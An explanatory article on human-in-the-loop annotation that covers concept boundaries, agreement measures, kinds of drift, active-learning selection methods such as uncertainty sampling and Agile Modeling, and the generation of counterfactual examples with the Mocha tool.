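# Human-in-the-loop annotation for aligning a model's concepts with what annotators mean

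## What concept boundaries are and how labels convey them

Human-in-the-loop annotation teaches a machine-learning model a category that a person has in mind, such as abusive posts, tweets with negative sentiment, or the pixels in a photograph that belong to a hand. People label examples, the model learns from the labels, and people then judge further examples, chosen or written based on what the model has learned so far. This is hard because each label applies to one case, while the person's category also covers cases nobody has looked at, so a model can reproduce all of its labels and still have learned a different category.

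### One scale, two lines

Suppose every post on a forum has a score from 0 to 100 for how insulting it is. An annotator (a person who labels examples) intends "abusive" to cover posts scoring 60 or higher, but a model trained on the annotator's labels applies it only to posts scoring 70 or higher. Each threshold is a *concept boundary*, the line between the cases that a person or model counts as instances of a concept and all other cases. Posts scoring from 60 to just under 70 form the *disagreement region*, the set of cases that the two boundaries classify differently. If scores are spread evenly over the scale, this region contains 10% of posts.

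A model can fit every training label and still draw the boundary in a different place from the annotator. Suppose posts are scored for severity, and the most severe post labelled "not abusive" scored 55, while the mildest one labelled "abusive" scored 85. Any cut between 55 and 85 fits every label, and a learner that chooses the midpoint puts it at 70. One more label, "abusive" on a post at 65, narrows the range to 55–65 and moves the midpoint to 60. A thousand more labels on posts below 50 or above 90 would have left the cut at 70. Labels convey a boundary only by narrowing the range where it can lie, so the choice of examples can matter more than their number.

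The line at 60 stands for the annotator's *intended meaning*, the classification that the annotator, or the task owner who wants the model, would endorse after reflection. Any single label may differ from it. If a tired annotator approves a post at 66, the label contradicts what that annotator means, and a model that follows it learns something nobody intended. The example stipulates the intended meaning, but in practice people have to infer it from labels, explanations and second thoughts. It may also have no sharp edge, since someone can be quite sure about a post at 80 and have no settled view of one at 61. Real posts don't come with a severity score. A model works from many features at once, so its boundary is more like a surface than a point on a scale, and it curves around cases such as sarcasm, quoted slurs and teasing between friends.

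### Putting numbers on the gap

Take 1,000 posts with evenly spread scores. The annotator counts 400 of them as abusive, and the model flags 300, all of which are among the 400. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, give the usual definitions of two measures for this situation. *Precision* is the share of the cases assigned to a category that really belong to it, here 300/300, or 1.00. *Recall* is the share of the category's true members that the classifier finds, here 300/400, or 0.75. *F1* combines them with equal weight:

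F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.5 / 1.75 ≈ 0.86

If the model had put its line at 50 instead of 70, it would have flagged 500 posts, with precision of 0.80, recall of 1.00 and F1 of about 0.89. With either line, the model disagrees with the annotator on exactly 100 posts, so its accuracy is 90%. Precision and recall, unlike accuracy, show which side of the annotator's line the model's line is on.

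Precision and recall take one party's labels as the standard. Agreement measures treat both parties alike, and the better ones subtract the agreement that would arise by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, in the form given by *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to such measures, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. With the model as the second annotator, Pₒ is 0.90. The annotator answers "abusive" 40% of the time and the model 30%, so by chance they would coincide on "abusive" in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of cases and on "not abusive" in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That makes Pₑ = 0.54, and κ = 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

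*Krippendorff's alpha* is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, Dₒ is 0.10. Pooling both parties' labels gives 35% "abusive", and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455 of the time, so alpha also comes to about 0.78. Alpha's advantage, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, is that it handles any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered scales as well as plain categories. Crowdsourced projects often need this flexibility because different people label different items. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how AI evaluations report reliability, faults a hate-speech study for averaging Cohen's kappa over pairs of annotators from a rotating pool when it should have used alpha or Fleiss' kappa (a related measure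 for three or more annotators).

Most forum posts are mild. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 posts score below 60, 30 score between 60 and 70, and 20 score 70 or more. With both lines unchanged, raw agreement rises to 97%, but recall drops to 0.40 and kappa to about 0.56. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha can look low when one label dominates, even if judges mostly agree, and therefore reports raw agreement alongside them. That is sensible, but the low kappa here reflects a real failure, since the model misses three in five abusive posts.

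### From what a person means to what a model does

An intended concept reaches the model through a written definition and a set of labels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate these stages using a framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. They start from a broad "background concept", narrow it to an explicit definition, turn the definition into instruments such as annotation guidelines and classifiers, and use those to obtain measurements. This lets people ask separately whether the definition captures what they care about and whether the labelling procedure captures the definition, two questions they tend to conflate.

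A definition can omit part of what its writers intended. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups, which one might define by a list of patterns such as equating a group with an animal. A colleague might point out that the list omits common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it omits calling them "inspirational". Annotators who applied the list perfectly would miss both. The survey *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (2025) notes that concepts like these have no standard definition. The choice of wording also greatly affects where the boundary falls. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) contrasts two moderation policies for hate speech. The permissive one removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanizes people on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or religion. The restrictive one removes any slur or disrespectful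 remark, whatever the intent, and resolves doubt in favour of removal, so it would remove a slur without dehumanizing intent that the permissive policy would allow.

A label's definition can be clear and still differ from the concept the task owner has in mind. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into "hate", "offensive" and "neutral" according to Twitter's policy at the time. They labeled abuse that did not target a protected group "offensive", a category the policy allowed. Those labels suit a study of how well a platform enforces its own rules. But if a task owner wanted to catch abusive posts in the ordinary sense and trained a model on the "hate" labels, the model would miss a great deal of abuse.

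Labels can also depart from the definition when it is loose, because annotators fill the gaps with their own ideas. Wallach and colleagues cite two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group is a stereotype. Tighter guidelines seem to help. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a dataset of arguments with an unstated part. During annotator training, agreement on a three-way labelling task, measured by alpha, rose from 0.100 to 0.412 over four rounds of refining the guidelines. Some of that gain may come from practice rather than clearer wording, and 0.412 still leaves plenty of disagreement.

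Creating labels automatically does not remove this kind of error. Lewis and Gale built their category "bonds" automatically, from keywords that a news agency had attached to its stories. The category included an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond and left out a story on rules for municipal bonds because its keyword was "MuniProbe". A classifier with perfect precision and recall on those labels would get both stories wrong.

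The last step, from labels to model, fails when the labels leave the boundary uncertain, as in the gap between 55 and 85. The problem is worse for rare concepts. Lewis and Gale point out that if one text in 1,000 belongs to the category and people can label only 500, a random sample will usually contain no positive examples. A model may also lack information that the annotator used. If it is given only the words of a post, it cannot take into account that the two people trading insults are old friends. The right repair depends on which step failed, because extra labels will not restore a pattern that the definition leaves out.

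### Five changes that go by the name of drift

A model's concepts can stop matching an annotator's over time, even if they matched well at first. Researchers call nearly every form of this "drift", a term that doesn't distinguish between the quite different things that may have changed.

| What changes | In the example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The lines stay at 60 and 70, but more posts now fall between them | Labels on recent posts |
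| The official definition | The task owner lowers the line from 60 to 50 | New labels for old posts scoring 50 to 60 |
| The annotator's own concept | The annotator comes to feel that 55 is already abusive | A decision about which meaning the model should follow |
| The annotator's care or speed | The annotator still means 60 but makes more slips | Rest, repeat labels, or dropping a bad batch |
| The model | Retraining moves its cut from 70 to 55 | An item-by-item comparison of the old and new versions |

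The standard formal definition of concept drift does not distinguish between a revised rule, a changed mind and a tired annotator. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) defines concept drift as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, so that Pₜ(X,Y) ≠ Pₜ₊w(X,Y) for some time t and window w. It separates a change in the inputs alone, P(X), from a change in how labels depend on inputs, P(Y|X). But when a person supplies Y, all three causes can produce the same shift in P(Y|X). The review also uses "label drift" for a change in how frequent each label is, and discusses drift in manual labelling under the same heading. Here *label drift* means only a mismatch that develops over time between the labels annotators give or intend and those the model predicts.

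A change in the data can increase disagreement between the model and the annotators even if both boundaries stay the same. If users learn to keep their insults just mild enough to escape the filter, and the share of posts scoring between 60 and 70 rises to 30%, disagreement triples.

When a concept's definition changes, some labels that were correct under the old definition become wrong. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical terms in papers on prion disease, the two annotators at first left "brain" unlabelled and later marked it as an anatomical location. Partway through, they also began labelling "died" and "death" as complications. The team applied the final rules to the whole corpus, which is the right remedy but is easier for a research dataset than for a platform that has been collecting labels for years.

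Shifts in an annotator's own concept, known as *concept evolution*, are harder to confirm. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, one annotator marked 5.6% of one group of items as "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests that the annotator's threshold changed between the two days. The study also included hidden repeats of items that annotators had already labelled, and this annotator gave the same answer on 67 of 80. Only two repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed away from it, too few to confirm the shift.

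Annotators can become less careful while their concept stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which nobody would plausibly revise the concept. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) reexamined a dataset of small pictures that people had sorted into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. They found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

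Faster labelling may be a poor sign that agreement between annotators is falling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students labelling tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, measured by a version of kappa whose chance term ignores how often annotators use each label. The median time per label also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9. But the students sped up most while agreement was steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The time between the first and last annotator's label on the same tweet predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 where all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 where more than a day separated them. The later batches were also more spread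 out and ran into end-of-term deadlines, so the time gap may be a marker of lower agreement rather than its cause.

Finally, the model's boundary moves whenever someone retrains it. In the example, retraining that shifts the cut from 70 to 55 raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, because it corrects the answers for posts between 60 and 70 and introduces errors only between 55 and 60. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies such new errors, called *negative flips*, where the old version's answer was right and the new version's is wrong. They can be numerous even when average scores barely change. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of classifiers on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Within a pair, accuracy differed by only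 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but the two classifiers gave different answers on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. When an annotator sees the model contradict last week's answer, retraining alone may be the cause.

### The annotation loop

The usual response to all these mismatches is to keep people and model in contact. An *annotation loop* consists of repeated rounds in which people label, the model learns, and new examples come up for labelling:

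1. Write down a working definition of the concept and label a few starting examples.
2. Train a model on all the labels so far.
3. Compare its answers with people's on examples kept aside for testing. Stop if they match well enough, or if time, money or patience has run out.
4. Use the current model to choose unlabelled examples, or to write new ones, whose labels should be informative.
5. Have people label them.
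6. Where the new cases expose a gap in the definition or a mistake in earlier labels, revise these.
7. Return to step 2.

The core of this procedure comes from *active learning*, training in which an algorithm selects the examples to be labelled next. In the 1980s, theorists studied algorithms that generate their own examples and ask a teacher about them. Lewis and Gale objected that a text generated this way would probably make no sense to a human teacher, a fair objection when no program could write fluent sentences on demand. By the early 1990s, several groups were instead selecting from existing examples. Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed in 1992, requests a label only when two classifiers that both fit the labels so far give different answers. Lewis and Gale used a single classifier and requested labels for the examples on which it was least certain, a method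 they named *uncertainty sampling*. Their four-step loop ran for as long as the "teacher is willing to label examples".

In their experiment, though, the teacher was a program that took every label from the agency's keywords, so fatigue and second thoughts could not affect the labels. Each run started with three news headlines in the target category and went through 249 rounds of four headlines each.

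Researchers in human-computer interaction put actual people in the teacher's role. The field's name for this approach comes from *Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003). Their tool, Crayons, let interface designers with no training in machine learning build an image classifier by painting. The designer marks a few pixels as skin or background, looks at how the resulting classifier labels the whole image, and paints again where it went wrong. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background. The second recovers most of the hand but labels some background as skin, and the designer corrects this with more paint. The person rather than the algorithm picks the next example, and the model has to retrain fast enough to keep that person's attention.

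*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes interactive machine learning as a process of rapid, small updates that each focus on one aspect of the model. It also gathers evidence against treating the teacher as an oracle. When a robot learner asked its users a constant stream of questions, some reported that they had "lost track" of what they were teaching. Music students who trained gesture-controlled instruments learned to give clearer examples, and some adjusted their goals to suit what the system could do. A close match at the end of such a session does not show that the model learned the person's original boundary, because the person may have changed that boundary to suit the model.

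## Choosing which existing examples to label

Most annotation projects have far more examples than anyone will label. In each round of active learning, a program scores every unlabelled example (together called the *pool*) by how informative its label is likely to be, then sends the highest-scoring ones to the annotator. Selection methods differ mainly in how they compute that score. We assume for now that the annotator always gives the same example the same label.

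### Finding a threshold by halving

Take 99 forum posts with severity scores from 1 to 99. The annotator calls every post from some score upward abusive, and the task is to find the lowest abusive score. There are 100 possibilities, including one for the case where no post is abusive. A question about the middle post rules out half of them whatever the answer. With the annotator's line at 60, the search runs like this:

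| Score of the post | Annotator's label | Where the lowest abusive score can still lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | not abusive | 51–100 |
| 75 | abusive | 51–75 |
| 63 | abusive | 51–63 |
| 57 | not abusive | 58–63 |
| 60 | abusive | 58–60 |
| 59 | not abusive | 60 |

Finding this line takes six answers, and no line takes more than seven, because seven halvings cut 100 possibilities down to one. In general, finding a line among n positions takes about log₂ n questions. Labelling the posts in random order would take 67 labels on average, because the annotator would have to continue until both 59 and 60 had come up. With 10,000 positions, halving takes at most 14 labels, while random order takes about 6,700 on average.

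This is the simplest form of uncertainty sampling. A model that puts its cut at the midpoint of the remaining range is least sure about the post there, so asking about that post halves the range. The method also relies on every answer being right, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the true cut.

### Why real concepts save less

Halving works because the posts are ordered, so each answer settles the label of every post on one side. Real posts have no such ordering, and an answer about a sarcastic post gives little information about how to label a quoted slur.

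Counting the possible boundaries shows how much of the saving is lost. A flat boundary (a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions) can split n points described by d features in at most 2 × Σ C(n−1, k) ways, where k runs from 0 to d and C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1. For 99 posts and ten features, that is about 3 × 10¹³ ways. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so even perfectly chosen questions cannot guarantee the exact boundary in fewer than 45 answers, almost half the pool. Not every post has to be classified correctly, and an approximate boundary takes fewer answers, but it is unrealistic to expect the saving of more than 90% seen in the one-dimensional case.

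Rare concepts cause a different problem because annotators can label many random examples without finding a positive one. When only one in 1,000 examples is positive, as in Lewis and Gale's case, each negative label rules out very little, and there is no interval to halve until a positive example bounds it. Practical systems therefore tend to search for likely positives first, then select examples the model is uncertain about.

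### Three formulas for uncertainty

With many features, the program needs a general measure of how unsure the model is. *D-CALM* (2023) lists the three usual measures. P(y|x) is the probability the model gives to label y on example x, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are its most likely and second most likely labels.

- *Least confidence* selects the example with the largest 1 − P(ŷ₁|x).
- *Margin* selects the example with the smallest P(ŷ₁|x) − P(ŷ₂|x).
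- *Entropy* selects the example with the largest −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over all labels.

For a yes-or-no concept, these rank examples identically. Let p be the probability of the likelier label, so that p is at least 0.5 and the other label has 1 − p. Least confidence becomes 1 − p, which falls as p rises. The margin becomes 2p − 1, which rises with p. Entropy becomes −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), whose slope, log((1−p)/p), is negative for every p above 0.5, so it falls too. All three therefore put the example with p closest to 0.5 first:

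| Model's probability of "abusive" | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.881 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.469 |

Experiments support this. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many selection methods on text and image datasets with rare classes. Least confidence and margin got the same accuracy to two decimal places on SST-2, a two-class dataset of movie-review sentences, but their accuracies differed on datasets with more classes. If a comparison finds that one of the three beats another on a yes-or-no concept, the difference must come from chance or an implementation detail.

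The choice of uncertainty measure starts to matter with three labels. Suppose the labels are "hate", "offensive" and "neutral", and the model gives one tweet probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Margin selects the first tweet because its top two labels are nearly tied. Least confidence and entropy select the second because its probabilities are spread more evenly across all three labels. A task owner who cares mostly about distinguishing hateful tweets from offensive ones would probably prefer margin.

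### Spreading labels out, or looking for positives

Uncertainty scores rate each example separately, so a batch of the highest-scoring examples can be redundant. The 100 most uncertain posts may include 40 near-copies of one joke. Selecting for *diversity* means choosing examples that cover the pool. It relies on *embeddings*, lists of numbers by which a pretrained model represents each example so that similar examples lie close together. To choose 100 examples, a simple version groups the pool into 100 clusters and takes the example nearest each cluster's centre. Many of the chosen posts are far from any boundary, and the model already classifies them correctly. Hybrid methods combine uncertainty and diversity. D-CALM clusters the pool first and takes the most uncertain examples within each cluster, while BADGE, a popular method, selects examples that would change the model a lot and in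 different ways.

A third approach is to label the examples that the model scores as most likely positive. This works well for finding instances of a rare concept but poorly for learning its boundary, since most of the answers will be "yes", as expected. Zhang and colleagues tested such a rule, "Most Likely", on their imbalanced version of SST-2. With 10% of the pool labeled, its test accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 78.7%, compared with 87.7% for random selection and 89.4% for margin selection.

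### Agile Modeling

The best-known test of such a loop with real users came from Google. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *Agile Modeling*, built a system for people who have a visual concept in mind, such as "gourmet tuna", and no training in machine learning. It works in five steps:

1. The user writes phrases that describe the concept ("seared tuna", "tuna sushi") and phrases for things easily confused with it ("canned tuna", "tuna sandwich").
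2. A pretrained model that embeds both text and images, either CLIP or ALIGN, retrieves the 100 images nearest to each phrase. The system draws 100 of these at random.
3. The user marks each image as positive or negative.
4. The system trains a small neural network on the image embeddings. The embeddings stay fixed, so the system computes them only once. It also adds 500,000 random images as automatic negatives, which is safe only because the concepts are rare.
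5. The network scores about 10 million unlabelled images, and the user rates the 100 with the smallest margins. The system retrains and repeats this step, for five rounds in all.

By the end, the user has rated 600 images. Fourteen volunteers took part, each with a different concept, ranging from "pie chart" to "healthy dish". They received only a name and a short description and decided the details themselves. The volunteer with "stop sign" counted real signs in traffic and excluded drawings, stickers and posters. Rating 100 images took 2 minutes 49 seconds on average, and the whole process took 24 minutes.

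The researchers compared the results with *zero-shot* models, which need no labels because they score an image by how close its embedding is to that of the concept's name. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC PR), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model trained on the first 100 ratings performed about as well as zero-shot. After five minutes of the user's time, the model was at least 3% better than zero-shot, and after 24 minutes it was 16% better, though the gains were levelling off by the third round. Switching the embeddings from CLIP to ALIGN mattered about as much as this labelling, raising the final AUC PR from 0.68 to 0.76.

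The study also compared models trained on users' ratings with models trained on crowd workers' ratings. The workers read instructions that the users had written after labelling, which included sample images and notes on difficult cases. Three workers voted on each image. One crowd set matched the users' 600 images, and another had 3,000. The researchers split the concepts into the seven on which zero-shot CLIP did worst ("hard") and the seven on which it did best ("easy"). On the hard concepts, models trained on 600 ratings by the user beat models trained on 3,000 by the crowd. On some easy ones, such as "hair coloring", models trained on the larger crowd set did better.

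That result fits the idea that labels reflect where one person draws a concept's boundary, and that five times as many labels based on a slightly different boundary won't make up for the mismatch. But "hard" here means hard for CLIP, and the hard group includes "astronaut" and "block tower", which hardly seem matters of taste. Each concept also had only one user, who labelled the test images too, so the crowd models lost on agreement with that user. That is the right standard if the classifier is for that user, but it doesn't measure whose idea of a healthy dish is better.

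The test images were also biased, because the researchers drew equal numbers from each tenth of the models' score range. About half of the test images were therefore positive, although most of the concepts made up less than 0.1% of the full collection, so the figures do not show how many false alarms a user would meet in ordinary use. The researchers also did not compare uncertainty sampling with random selection, and some of the 16% would presumably have come from any 500 further labels on reasonably relevant images. The one other selection method they tried, which mixes small margins with likely positives, did about equally well.

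Later systems kept the basic design. *The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to wildlife recordings. An ecologist starts from a single clip, for example of a juvenile honeycreeper, and has a working classifier in under an hour. *Modeling Collaborator* (2024) uses other models for much of the rating, and Agile Deliberation helps users revise the definition.

### Confidently wrong regions

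Uncertainty sampling can miss examples that the model confidently mislabels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts insult people in code, with emoji or mock compliments, and that the model has learned from plain insults. It gives each coded post a 2% chance of being abusive. The annotator would recognize every one as abusive at a glance, but their margin of 0.96 puts them near the bottom of the list, so the program can go through all its rounds without selecting any of them. The model then seems settled because few uncertain cases are left, even though a whole kind of abuse is still in the disagreement region.

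The threshold example avoids this problem because the posts are ordered so that everything above an abusive post is also abusive. A real model extrapolates without that guarantee. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes the general risk that uncertainty sampling, for lack of exploration, can keep selecting examples that do not improve the classifier at all.

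Pretraining can help a model select examples that clarify which concept is intended. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied data that leave this unclear. For example, if every training example is a red square or a blue circle, the labels could be based on colour or shape, and labelling a blue square would show which. In their main test, 95% of landbirds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, so a model could fit most labels using only the background. Uncertainty sampling with a pretrained model selected the mismatched birds far more often than chance would, and needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random selection. Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or did harm.

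The birds and the coded insults probably differ in what the model can represent. A pretrained vision model represents both bird and background, and when the two point to different labels, its probability moves towards the middle. In a coded insult, every feature the model uses points to "harmless", so there is no conflict for an uncertainty score to detect. Pretraining helps when the model has the right feature but has not yet learned to rely on it.

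The simplest protection against blind spots is to label some examples at random. In *The Speed-up Factor*, a study of how to measure the benefit of selection, Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) choose 5% of every batch this way so that every item stays eligible. Five rounds of 100 labels would then include 25 random ones. If coded insults are 10% of the pool, the chance that at least one of the 25 is a coded insult is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If they are 1%, the chance is about 22%, so a small random share finds common blind spots but misses most rare ones.

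Dumoulin and colleagues deliberately select more varied clips, mixing the highest-scoring ones with others from across the whole range of scores. Another option is to let the person choose more of the examples. *Overview-Based Examples Selection in Mixed-Initiative Interactive Concept Learning* describes CueFlik, an image-search tool that shows users an overview of the images to guide them towards good training examples. Users chose better examples with it than with the previous best design. None of these methods helps if the pool contains no coded insults.

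### How much selection still saves

Choosing examples carefully could matter more with large pretrained models, as in the bird experiment, or it could matter less, because a model that has already learned a lot needs few labeled examples however they are chosen. Recent comparisons support both possibilities.

Kath and colleagues propose comparing selection methods by their *speed-up factor*, the number of labels a method needs to reach a given performance divided by the number random selection needs. A value of 0.5 means the method needs half as many labels, and a value above 1 means it is worse than random. Uncertainty sampling scored 0.22 on a single category of everyday photographs, but 1.13 when the model had to learn all 80 categories at once from a smaller pool of 2,000 of these photographs. Selecting for diversity scored 1.83 on one topic of news stories. Most people who want to teach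 a model their own category have one concept and a large pool, so the 0.22 is encouraging for them, but a result from a single category is weak evidence.

Selection seems to help most reliably when classes are imbalanced. In one of Zhang and colleagues' imbalanced sets of news articles, least-confidence selection reached 75.9% with a tenth of the pool labeled, while random selection reached only 73.4% with twice as many labels. But in another imbalanced version of the same data, both methods reached 62.0% with a tenth of the pool labeled.

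Choosing which examples to label brings small gains on ordinary image datasets. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that selection alone improved on random selection by 1–4%, while pretraining and *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the labelled images) improved results by up to 60%. With both of these, uncertainty methods still added a little, but diversity methods often added nothing. A task owner should therefore get a good pretrained model before working on selection.

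*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) used the same setup as Google's system, a simple classifier on fixed embeddings from large language models, on ten text tasks. A diverse first batch helped when it had fewer than about 300 labels, but the advantage faded within five to ten rounds. After that, margin was most often the best method, winning in over 35% of cases, while entropy and BADGE each won in about 20%. Margin dominated the simpler tasks but did poorly on several of the complex ones.

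The most negative result concerns preferences rather than categories. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on pairs of answers labelled by which was better. Active selection brought a negligible gain and took about 20 times the computing time per round. Their method first takes the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, but then picks the pairs of answers with the *largest* difference according to the model, so it does not cleanly test the value of labelling examples near a boundary. Other models supplied the labels, and the trained models had at most 7 billion parameters. Selection did prevent some training runs with one small model from collapsing. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which studies models that grade steps of reasoning, 256,000 selected examples clearly beat the same number chosen at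 random, so selection can still help language models.

Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers run the comparisons. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) assembled 4.6 million combinations of dataset, model, batch size and other settings, and argue that studies with different settings can agree only by chance. In one early study they review, random selection beat most strategies in 89% of experiments. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that results for random selection vary by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, which is more than many claimed gains. It also reports that selection strategies tend to lose their advantage over random selection when there are very few starting labels, when batches are large, and when the data differ from what the model was trained on.

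*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of people who work on language technology, found that doubt about the savings was among the main obstacles to using active learning. A similar survey more than 15 years earlier had found the same. Whether a saving is worthwhile depends on how long each label takes. In Google's study, users spent about 17 of the 24 minutes rating images and 7 waiting for the machine, so cutting the ratings by a fifth would have saved them less than three and a half minutes. If each label takes a specialist ten minutes, the same cut of 120 labels saves 20 hours.

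## Writing and generating new examples near the boundary

A pool can be large and still lack the examples that would show which concept the annotator has in mind. Suppose the annotator counts a post as abusive if it uses a slur against someone, while the model has learned to flag any post that contains a slur. The two concepts differ on posts that quote a slur to condemn it. If the pool has no such posts, every label fits both concepts, and even labelling the whole pool would not correct the model.

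A pool of examples can easily miss rare cases. If one post in 10,000 quotes a slur to condemn it, a pool of 5,000 posts has about a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. A forum that receives a million posts a month will still get about 100 such posts, and the model will wrongly flag them all.

The alternative is to create the missing cases. Language models can now write them fluently, which largely answers Lewis and Gale's objection to generated examples. Deciding what to write is harder, because most new sentences would be as uninformative as existing ones. Researchers have tried slightly editing existing examples, generating examples on which two models disagree, and asking people to write examples that make the model fail.

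### Changing as little as possible

A *counterfactual example* is an existing example edited as little as possible so that its label may differ. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. If we replace only the meat with cheese and the person still calls the result a sandwich, the definition was too narrow.

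An edited pair is informative because the parts that stay the same cannot explain a change of label. Take a simple model that decides whether a restaurant review is about the food by adding up a weight for each word and checking whether the total is above zero. Suppose an annotator decides that "Breakfast was delicious" is about the food and "Breakfast was pretty cheap" is not. The weights must then satisfy

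w(breakfast) + w(was) + w(delicious) > 0 ≥ w(breakfast) + w(was) + w(pretty) + w(cheap)

The first two weights appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves w(delicious) > w(pretty) + w(cheap). A model that relied on the word "breakfast" alone could not fit both labels. If the two reviews were unrelated, almost any word in them could account for the difference in labels. But the model learns only about the words that changed between the paired reviews, so it would need other pairs to learn about "bland" or "undercooked".

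People can write the edits themselves. In 2020 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowd workers turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. This is slow work. *An Interactive Human-Machine Learning Interface for Collecting and Learning from Complex Annotations* (Erskine, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method for data that can be plotted in two dimensions. The annotator draws an arrow from a point in the direction in which its label should flip. If f is the model's probability for the point's current class, training adds a penalty of |s + 1|, where s = tanh(20 × the slope of f along the arrow). The penalty is close to 0 if f falls steeply along the arrow and close to 2 if it rises steeply. They demonstrate this on nine labelled points. Text has no visible direction in which to draw an arrow, so for film reviews the researchers used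 the direction from each review to its edited version, and somebody still has to write that edit.

*Variation theory*, associated with the education researcher Ference Marton, similarly holds that people learn which features define a concept by seeing one feature vary while the others stay constant. For example, students who see triangles turned to different angles can work out that orientation doesn't matter, but they also need to see a four-sided shape to learn that the number of sides does.

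According to *structural alignment theory*, which comes from the work of the psychologist Dedre Gentner, people compare two things by first matching up their corresponding parts and then focusing on differences between the matched parts. A car and a plane both have engines, so people readily notice that one engine is bigger. They may pay less attention to the wings, which match nothing on the car, even though wings are more central to what a plane is. If the theory applies to annotation, it may help to show annotators an edited sentence alongside the original and mark the words that changed.

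### Mocha

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built both theories into a labelling tool called Mocha. It works with a classifier made of short, readable rules, and goes through these steps:

1. The user labels some sentences. After every ten labels, the tool looks for patterns that match the sentences with a given label and exclude the others. From food reviews labelled "product", for example, it might learn the rule (delicious)|(good), which matches any sentence containing either word or a synonym.
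2. The tool takes a sentence that matches the rule, such as "Breakfast was delicious", and a different target label, such as "price". A language model suggests phrases that should fit the rule but concern price: "well priced", "pretty cheap", "worst deal" and "good but overpriced".
3. The language model rewrites the sentence around one of these phrases, changing as little else as possible. This might give "Breakfast was pretty cheap".
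4. The tool keeps the new sentence if it still matches the rule and the language model now assigns it the target label.
5. The user sees the new sentence below the original, with unchanged words in grey and changed words in black, and accepts or rejects the suggested label. A colour marks the words that triggered the rule. The classifier then learns new rules from all the labels.

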